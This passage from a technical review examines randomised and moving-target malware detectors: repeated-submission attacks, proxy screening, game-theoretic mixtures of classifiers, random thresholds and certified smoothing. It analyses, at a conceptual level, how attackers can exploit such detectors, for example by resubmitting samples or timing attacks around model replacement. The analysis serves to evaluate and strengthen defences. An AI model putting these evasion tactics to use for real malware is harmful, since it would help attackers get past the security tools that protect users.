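Knowing the training data didn't always help the query attacks. Rashid and Such describe the grey-box version as about 20% more successful than the black-box version, but its average on AndroZoo was about 11 points lower. The two averages may cover different query limits, which would make them hard to compare.

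#### The defence that did vary its answers

StratDef provides the best evidence on the effect of randomness, and it did much better than the other moving-target defences in several tests. Fewer than 1% of the black-box transfer samples evaded it on AndroZoo, and the black-box query attack succeeded only about 20% of the time on Drebin. Grey-box attackers with queries were much more successful, and Rashid and Such conclude that such attackers could evade StratDef well.

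Some of StratDef's strength may come from its mix of models. Rashid and Such also combined the same models in a deterministic vote, a comparison missing from the RHMD experiments. Random selection did better than majority voting against the black-box query attack, where voting gave little protection. In the grey-box transfer test on Windows data, no samples evaded StratDef and fewer than ten evaded the majority vote, so most of the protection in that test didn't depend on random selection.

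A veto vote, which labels a program as malware if any model does, was also hard to evade but raised many false alarms. Rashid and Such didn't set the defences to the same false-alarm rate, so some of the differences between the defences may come from how strictly each was set.

### Submitting the same malware again

An attacker doesn't need a better proxy if the same sample might pass on another attempt. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this weakness the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a detector catches a sample with probability *p* on each independent run, it catches the sample *N* times in a row with probability *p*ᴺ. Fixing the noise in advance makes the detector deterministic. It still catches the same share of samples on average, but the attacker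 gains nothing by repeating a sample.

Lucas and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing, the method described earlier that takes a vote over noisy copies of a photograph. The randomised version's accuracy fell with more attempts and dropped below the fixed version's, even when each answer combined 100 copies. They used ordinary test photographs that no attacker had altered, so this result measures only the effect of repetition.

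The effect on malware depends on how the chance of evasion is spread across samples. Take Islam and colleagues' transfer rate of 5.85%. If every sample has that chance on each independent attempt, at least one of 12 attempts succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9415¹² ≈ 51%.

With 50 attempts, the probability is about 95%. If instead the same 5.85% of samples always evade and the rest never do, repetition gains nothing. The same average is also compatible with many cases in between:

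| Chance of evasion per attempt | Evade within 12 attempts | Evade within 50 attempts | Evade in both of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.85% for every sample | 51% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 1% for half the samples, 10.7% for the other half | 43% | 70% | 0.6% |
| 58.5% for a tenth of the samples, zero for the rest | 10% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 100% for 5.85% of the samples, zero for the rest | 5.85% | 5.85% | 5.85% |

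A single average doesn't distinguish these cases, but running every sample twice would help. Out of 1,000 samples, about three would evade detection both times in the first case and about 58 in the last. Separating the first case from the second would take more runs.

Rashid and Such measured something close to this, the repeat evasion rate, by submitting each sample 100 times and counting how often it evaded the target. The rate averaged 100% for the defences with fixed answers. Those defences also blocked some samples every time, so the average must cover only samples that had already evaded once.

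Against StratDef, the average repeat rate for transferred samples was 95% on Drebin, 65.4% on AndroZoo and 53% on the Windows data. If every sample had the same small chance of evading StratDef, the repeat rate would have been equally small. Some samples therefore seem to have been much more likely to evade it than others, though the AndroZoo figure is uncertain because so few samples evaded StratDef there.

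A query attack that stops at the first "benign" answer counts a lucky pass as a success, so its success rate can overstate how reliably its samples evade the detector. On AndroZoo and the Windows data, samples from black-box query attacks evaded StratDef again only about 54% of the time, which means an attacker could not rely on any one of them to work later.

#### Choosing the best sample first

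Repetition works best when all samples have a similar chance of evading, but an attacker can also benefit when the chances differ. An attacker who owns a similar detector, as in the hardware papers, could test many samples privately and use only those that evade most reliably. If 5.85% of samples always evade, this screening would find them, but it would gain the attacker nothing if every sample has the same chance. A defender therefore needs to know how the chances are distributed to tell whether repetition or screening is the greater threat.

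A deterministic detector doesn't stop an attacker who keeps trying different samples. If 5.85% of samples evade it and the attacker submits 12 unrelated ones, at least one gets through about 51% of the time. Randomness helps the attacker only in that a failed sample can succeed when resubmitted unchanged.

Whether randomness helps the defender also depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose an attacker sends one sample to 50 machines, each with a 5.85% chance of missing it. If the machines' detectors are randomised independently, about three miss it on average, and there is a 95% chance that at least one does. If they all run the same deterministic detector, there is a 5.85% chance that all 50 miss it and a 94.15% chance that none do. The average number of misses is the same in both cases, but an attacker who needs to get past only one detector would prefer the randomised ones.

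### When failed attempts have a cost

Lucas and colleagues assume that attempts are cheap and carry little risk. In practice, a security team may notice repeated attempts, and a failed one may give the team a copy of the malware that it can use to write a signature. Suppose each attempt has a 5.85% chance of success, and each failure has a probability *c* of getting the sample blocked everywhere. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds with that sample is

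0.0585 / (0.0585 + 0.9415*c*).

This is 55% if *c* is 5%, 24% if *c* is 20%, and 5.85% if every failure exposes the sample. A response that catches one failure in five therefore removes most of the benefit of unlimited attempts. The response doesn't affect tests on the attacker's own machine unless the detector there reports them.

Query limits can also help. Morphence resisted query attacks slightly better than the other moving-target defences when the attacker had few queries. But the attacks needed fewer than 100 queries on average to evade most defences on the Android data and fewer than 150 on the Windows data, so a high limit would do little. An attacker who trains proxies on independently labelled programs needs no queries to prepare a sample.

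Rashid and Such also showed that an attacker could estimate how often Morphence replaced its models by submitting one sample repeatedly and watching for its label to change. The attacker could then finish the attack before the next replacement. Rashid and Such recommend making changes at times that don't depend on users' queries, and combining moving-target defences with a system that looks for suspicious patterns across queries.

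A recent test on electricity grids also suggests that limiting what attackers observe is worthwhile. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) studied attackers who forge sensor readings. Detection fell as the attackers collected more past measurements to learn from. It fell fastest when the operator chose each defence by weighing its costs and benefits, and stayed highest when the operator chose at random. The detector checks readings against a model of the grid, so its detection rates don't carry over to malware.

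Some researchers prove guarantees of robustness instead of testing against particular attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives a guarantee against attacks that replace part of a file or insert content into it. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) uses randomised smoothing against malware that rewrites its own code. Such a guarantee holds against any attacker who stays within its stated limits, including one who knows about the randomness, but not against other kinds of change.

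### What a credible test must report

A test of a randomised detector needs a deterministic version for comparison. When Lucas and colleagues fixed the noise in DiffPure, an image defence that adds noise and then removes it with a generative model, its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%. Alternating among only three fixed noise patterns restored it. They conclude that most of the robustness came from removing the noise, not from unpredictability, and advise designers to avoid randomness where possible. But the 21-point difference suggests that varying the noise either improved robustness or made the attack less effective. Lucas and colleagues also cite evidence that randomness hinders attackers who can only query a model, and many malware authors are in that position.

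A deterministic version is also easier to search thoroughly. If an attacker can make or omit each of ten changes, a researcher can test all 1,024 combinations with one run each. Lucas and colleagues used a similar search on small sets of directions in images. Against one deterministic defence, it found 95% of the known vulnerable images, while a single run of a gradient attack found 63%.

A credible report on a randomised detector should include:

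- Results against an attacker who knows the models and how the detector generates its randomness, but not the random values it will use. If secrecy provides part of the protection, this will show how much.
- Results from both an averaging attack and a search for samples that evade each component, using whichever does better on each sample. The researchers should show that averaging over more runs no longer helps the attack.
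- Transfer rates for proxies trained on repeated answers, and for samples that evade several kinds of proxy.
- The same tests on a deterministic version with fixed noise or a vote among the same models, at the same false-alarm rate for whole programs.
- Each sample's probability of evasion before and after alteration, including samples that never evade, and the share that evade within 1, 10 and 50 attempts.
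- Whether the noise is independent between attempts, measured on the real device if the randomness comes from hardware.
- The number of queries used to prepare and submit each sample, and what the detector does after a failed attempt.
- The share of evasive samples that still work when someone builds and runs them.

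## When a randomised detector is better than the best deterministic one

Researchers use game theory to weigh the benefits of a randomised detector against its drawbacks. In their models, the defender chooses a detector, which may be a random mixture, and the attacker responds with the best available attack. The researchers then work out which detector minimises the defender's loss. Their answers differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about the attacker.

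### Two classifiers

Vorobeychik and Li consider a defender who has two classifiers and uses the less accurate one with probability *p*. The defender wants the attacker's copying error to be high and the detector's error to be low, and gives these aims weights of *b* and 1 − *b*, respectively. Let *D* be the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be their error rates, with *e*₁ the larger.

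As *p* rises from 0 to 1/2, the copying error rises by *D* per unit of *p* and the detector's own error by *e*₁ − *e*₂. The defender's overall score therefore changes at a constant rate:

*bD* − (1 − *b*)(*e*₁ − *e*₂).

If this is positive, the best choice is *p* = 1/2, because the copying error falls again beyond that point. If it is negative, the defender should always use the better classifier. This is Theorem 3.1 in Vorobeychik and Li's paper. The all-or-nothing result surprised them, because in other security problems the best probabilities usually shift gradually towards the stronger option.

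In the earlier example with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, *D* is 0.3 if the classifiers share no mistakes. With *b* = 0.5, the two sides of the comparison are 0.15 and 0.05, so mixing is better. With *b* = 0.2, they are 0.06 and 0.08, so it is better to use the more accurate classifier alone. Mixing is better whenever *b* is above 0.25. If the less accurate classifier also made all of the more accurate one's mistakes, *D* would be 0.1 and mixing would be better only when *b* was above 0.5.

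In the theorem, copying error is itself a benefit to the defender, but an attacker can still evade the detector using a proxy with a large copying error. Vorobeychik and Li therefore also model the attacks.

### Targeted and indiscriminate attacks

In a targeted attack, the attacker builds an input to evade one of the two classifiers, and by the earlier assumption it evades the other with probability 1 − *D*. An attack on the first classifier therefore succeeds with probability 1 − *D* + *pD*, and an attack on the second with probability 1 − *pD*. The attacker picks the attack that is more likely to succeed, so the defender does best by making the two probabilities equal, at *p* = 1/2. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − *D*/2.

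In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tampers with a broad range of inputs and can't choose them to suit the classifier. In the simpler version of this model, the tampering causes errors on a share *f* of inputs whichever classifier the defender uses. The remaining inputs are subject to the classifier's ordinary error rate, so the better classifier is the better choice. With the same two classifiers and *f* = 30%, the results are:

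| | Better classifier only | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a targeted attack | 100% | 85% |
| Error rate under an indiscriminate attack | 37% | 40.5% |

The exception is when the more accurate classifier is also easier to tamper with, because mixing may then lead the attacker to target the less accurate one. If tampering affects 20% of inputs when aimed at the more accurate classifier but 10% when aimed at the other, mixing can reduce the error rate from 28% to 23.5%. This works only if the attacker targets the classifier that best matches the detector's answers. An attacker who wants to cause the most errors would still target the more accurate classifier.

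In the targeted model, mixing accurate classifiers offers little protection because they rarely disagree. If the error rates were 2% and 1%, *D* could be at most 3%, and a targeted attack would still succeed at least 98.5% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend using poor classifiers to increase disagreement.

The 85% could be too high, because evasive inputs may transfer less often than they do in the model. In the large Android study, 41.3% of finished samples evaded a target whose classifier and features both differed from the proxy's. If the defender's two classifiers were that different, an attack on one would evade the mixture about 71% of the time.

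#### Malware sent to many people

Vorobeychik and Li describe spam as closer to indiscriminate and spear phishing (deceptive messages written for particular people) as closer to targeted. They also count malware written to steal a company's secrets as targeted. Mass-distributed malware could be either, because "targeted" here describes how the attacker chooses the input, not how many people receive it.

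An attack is targeted if the malware's author tests the malware against a proxy before sending it to a million people. It is closer to indiscriminate if the author makes the same kinds of random change to every file without testing any of them. Random changes can still be effective. In tests by Kozák and colleagues, they evaded commercial antivirus products more often than changes learned from a proxy.

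A detector will probably face both targeted and indiscriminate attacks. With the figures in the table, mixing gains 15 percentage points against targeted attacks and loses 3.5 against indiscriminate ones, so mixing is better overall if more than about 19% of attacks are targeted. But this calculation treats a false alarm as no worse than a missed attack. On a network with 80 benign files for every malicious one, most of the loss could be false alarms, and the operator might need a much larger share of targeted attacks to justify mixing.

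### Random thresholds

A defender can also keep one classifier and vary its threshold. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014) study attackers who choose how strong to make an attack. For example, someone guessing passwords can try more per second, but this makes the attack easier to detect.

Suppose a lax threshold misses attacks worth up to 10 to the attacker and a strict one misses attacks worth up to 4. An attacker who is caught loses 2. If the defender uses the strict threshold with probability *q*, an attack worth 10 earns 10(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 10 − 12*q*, on average. An attack worth 4 evades both thresholds and always earns 4, so the attacker prefers it when *q* is above 1/2. The defender then faces only the weaker attack, but has the strict threshold's extra false alarms just over half the time. If an attacker who is caught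 lost 20 instead, the defender would need the strict threshold just over a fifth of the time.

Lisý and colleagues calculated the benefit of randomising the threshold for 34 detection curves from a real network intrusion detector. Each curve shows how many attacks the detector catches at each false-alarm rate. Compared with the best fixed threshold, randomising cut the defender's expected loss by 15% on average if the defender announced the probabilities in advance, and by 9% if both sides chose at the same time. Announcing the probabilities helps the defender because the attacker can then see that a weaker attack is the better choice. The defender must still keep secret which threshold is used each time.

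These savings depend on the costs that Lisý and colleagues assumed, and some of their solutions would be impractical for a malware scanner. In one, the defender spends 13.5% of the time at a threshold that flags almost 80% of benign events. This alone would add nearly 11 percentage points to the average false-alarm rate, which production malware detectors need to keep below 0.1%.

The model also assumes that the attacker would settle for a weaker attack. Malware that sends spam could run more slowly to avoid a hardware detector, but malware that has to encrypt a disk may have no useful weaker version. An attacker who can easily retry the strong attack may prefer to do that.

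#### Thresholds on value to the attacker

In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau model a game in which the defender can use any classifier but doesn't know which of several types of attacker will appear. They find that the game has an equilibrium only if both sides randomise. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

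Their solution sets a limit on how much the attacker can gain. If a feature vector *v* is worth *U*(*v*) to the attacker when undetected and costs *L*(*v*) when detected, and the limit is *G*, the detector has to flag *v* with a probability of at least

(*U*(*v*) − *G*) / (*U*(*v*) + *L*(*v*)).

If the result is negative, the detector never needs to flag *v*. In the earlier example, a limit of 4 gives the strong attack a detection probability of (10 − 4)/(10 + 2), or 1/2, and the weak one zero. With several types of attacker, the detector uses the highest probability that any of them requires. It can produce all these probabilities by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and flagging every vector whose required probability is at least that number.

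The result assumes that whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. It also assumes the attacker can choose any feature vector, whereas a malware author has to start from a working program. The defender also needs a good estimate of what each vector is worth to an attacker, which may be harder to get for malware than for bank fraud, one of the uses Roussillon and Loiseau have in mind.

### A prediction game with PDF malware

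In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) put randomness into training. The learner chooses a probability distribution for the weights of a linear classifier, and a simulated attacker chooses one for the altered samples. Each side tries to minimise its own expected loss and knows the other's loss function and options.

The researchers tested the new classifier on 5,993 malicious and 5,951 benign PDF files, using 114 features that record whether a file contains certain keywords. The attacker knew the classifier perfectly and could only add keywords. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the new classifier detected much more of the altered malware than a standard support vector machine did, but slightly less of the unaltered malware.

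A deterministic classifier designed to resist changes to a limited number of features showed a similar improvement. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the benefit in their spam tests to more even weights, which force the attacker to change more features. A deterministic classifier can also have even weights, so the experiment doesn't show that randomness helped. The researchers leave the role of randomness for future work.

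### Mixtures against every deterministic classifier

Some researchers have asked whether a mixture can beat the best possible deterministic classifier. They assume the attacker knows everything about the detector except its random draws, so their results leave out any benefit from making the detector harder to copy.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of two classifiers beats it. The mixture combines that classifier with the best response to the optimal attack on it. In their illustration, an attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on eight points and an adversarially trained one on seven. Against an equal mixture, two attacks always succeed and nine succeed half the time, so the attacker fools it on an average of 6.5 points.

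The proof requires each attack to carry a penalty, λ, on a scale where certain success is worth 1. The mixture must use the first classifier with a probability above both λ and 1 − λ. If λ is 0.2, for example, it could use the first classifier 85% of the time. An attack that fools only the second classifier then has an expected value of 0.15, which is less than the penalty, so it isn't worth making. An attack that fools only the first succeeds 85% of the time instead of always.

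As λ approaches zero, the mixture has to use the first classifier almost all the time, and its advantage disappears. Altering and sending another malware sample may take very little effort, and then the theorem guarantees little advantage. The accuracy gain that Pinot and colleagues measured on images also disappeared when Dbouk and Shanbhag used a more effective attack on the same kind of mixture.

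#### When one alteration can't fool every model

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give the exact condition for a mixture to beat the best of its own classifiers. They measure adversarial risk, which is the error rate when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. At each input, they compare two probabilities:

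- the probability that the mixture uses a classifier the attacker could fool with some change, which may be different for each classifier
- the highest probability with which a single change fools the mixture.

The mixture's adversarial risk is the average risk of its classifiers minus the average "matching penny gap", named after a game in which each player tries to outguess the other. The mixture therefore beats the best classifier if the average gap is larger than the accuracy lost by not using that classifier every time. In one example, no linear classifier can have a risk below 1/3, but an equal mixture of two has a risk of 1/4.

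The same paper proves that for any randomised classifier with two labels, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. This doesn't contradict the first result, because the deterministic classifier may combine the models in a way that none of them can match alone.

Suppose a malware sample can evade model A or model B, but no permitted change evades both. Each model flags 7% of benign programs, and both flag the same 2%, so 12% set off at least one of them:

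| Rule | Evasive malware missed | Benign programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either model does | 0% | 12% |
| Flag only if both models do | 100% | 2% |
| Choose one model at random | 50% | 7% |

The random rule's figures are exactly halfway between those of the two deterministic rules. So however the operator weights misses and false alarms, at least one of the deterministic rules has a weighted total as low as the random rule's.

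The same reasoning works for any randomised detector. Let π(*x*) be its probability of flagging input *x*. An equivalent detector draws a threshold at random and flags *x* if π(*x*) reaches it. The malware author's best alteration is the one with the lowest π, whatever the threshold. The randomised detector's risk is therefore the average of the risks at fixed thresholds, and at least one fixed threshold has a risk no higher than that average.

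That step fails in the games with random thresholds, because a strong attack is best against a lax threshold and a weak one against a strict threshold. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold therefore can't choose an attack that is best against all of them. The step also fails when attacking carries a penalty, because the attacker would attack at some thresholds and give up at others. Randomness can therefore help when the attacker faces a trade-off, but it doesn't reduce the lowest possible risk when the attacker only wants the file to pass.

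#### Limits of the deterministic result

An operator may be unable to use the best deterministic rule. If the limit on false alarms were 7% in the example, the operator could choose a model at random but couldn't use the "either" rule. Making each model's threshold stricter would bring that rule's false alarms down to 7%, though it might then miss some of the evasive malware. When the thresholds can be adjusted this way, choosing a model at random will often add little.

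A defender may also not know how to train a good deterministic classifier, even knowing that one exists. Averaging the models' scores isn't always safe. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* gives an example in which averaging two linear classifiers results in a higher adversarial risk than using either one alone. A random choice between models can never have a higher risk than the worst of them.

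When a classifier has more than two labels, randomness can reduce the lowest possible risk. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) construct several data distributions in which the reduction is significant. This could matter for a system that sorts malware into families, but not for a detector that chooses between "malware" and "benign".

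### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the vote over random copies described earlier, uses randomness to make answers more stable. Suppose a detector uses 1,000 copies of a file. If each copy has a 60% chance of being labelled malware, the majority will almost never label the file benign. If the chance is 51%, the majority will label it benign about a quarter of the time. Only files very close to the boundary therefore still get noticeably different answers between runs.

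Stable votes make it possible to prove guarantees. *RS-Del* (2023) does this for malware by randomly deleting bytes from each copy. If the detector deletes each byte with probability *d* and an attacker inserts *r* bytes into a file, the detector deletes all the inserted bytes with probability *dʳ*, leaving a copy that could equally have come from the original file. If every copy of the original would be labelled malware, at least a share *dʳ* of the altered file's copies will be too, so the majority vote cannot change if *dʳ* is above 1/2.

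For 128 inserted bytes, this calculation requires *d* to be about 99.5%, which leaves about 5,400 bytes of a one-megabyte file in each copy. To guarantee the result against 10,000 inserted bytes, the detector would have to classify each copy from about 70 bytes. An operator could instead flag a file when 10% of its copies look malicious. With *d* still at about 99.5%, the guarantee would then cover 425 inserted bytes, but the detector would probably flag more benign files.

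*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* reports a certified accuracy of 91% for random deletion against changes of up to 128 bytes. This means the detector labels 91% of test files correctly and, with high confidence, no combination of up to 128 deleted, inserted or substituted bytes can change those labels. But the paper describes 128 bytes as too few to be much use, because many known attacks change more.

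#### Guarantees without random answers

Some later methods divide the file into parts instead of deleting bytes at random. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* describes DRSM, a 2023 method that applies this approach to MalConv. If a file has 20 equal parts and 15 of them look malicious, an attacker who overwrites one continuous stretch shorter than a part can affect at most two. At least 13 parts still look malicious, so the majority can't change. The attacker could get around this guarantee by making small changes in many places.

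This kind of detector gives the same answer every time, so a guarantee doesn't require random answers. The same table of earlier work includes CertRob, a 2024 PDF malware detector that applies smoothing to features and accounts for which changes are possible in a real file. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* itself groups related features, then hides some groups and adds noise to others.

Guarantees against byte changes can't be compared directly with guarantees against feature changes. One added instruction may change a single feature but shift thousands of bytes, and adding a large block of unused data may barely affect the features.

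### The costs of random answers

Random answers usually reduce accuracy somewhat. An equal mixture of two classifiers is less accurate than the better one by half the difference between their error rates, which was five percentage points in the first example. The simulated undervolted detector lost about two percentage points.

Randomised detectors can also make false alarms harder to manage. Suppose a detector scans the same 10,000 benign files every day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A deterministic detector flags the same ten files each time, so an analyst can check them once and add them to an exceptions list. A randomised detector that gives every file an independent 0.1% chance of an alarm also flags about ten files a day, but around 296 different files over 30 days. Noise mostly affects files near the boundary, so a more realistic case might be 100 files that each have a 10% chance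 of an alarm each day. About 96 of them would be flagged at least once in 30 days.

A randomised detector can give different results for the same file, which makes incidents harder to investigate. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that a randomised classifier has no fixed set of samples that evade it. If malware with a 5.85% chance of evasion gets into a company's network, the detector will probably catch it when investigators scan the file again. They can't tell from this whether the detector missed it by chance or wasn't working properly at the time. Similarly, a benign file that set off an alarm may pass when an analyst rescans it.

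None of the studies discussed here measured how much extra work this causes for a security team. Some of it may be avoidable if the detector logs its random choices, such as which model or threshold it used, so that an analyst can repeat the decision exactly. The logs need protection, because randomness doesn't help against an attacker who can use them to predict future choices. Faults in an undervolted processor can't be logged this way, because they come from the hardware and not from a stored random number.

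The operator can also separate the score from the decision. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) uses learning to estimate what attackers prefer, then randomises the decision within practical limits. A malware detector could give a file the same score on every run and randomise only which suspicious files it blocks or inspects. An investigator could then reproduce the score, even if not the decision.

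If repeatable answers matter more than unpredictability, a designer can fix the randomness in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a majority vote over a fixed set of random draws can perform nearly as well against attacks as the original randomised classifier. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. An attacker who can make or omit each of 30 changes has about a billion options. Doubling the number of possible changes to 60 squares the number of options but only doubles the number of draws.
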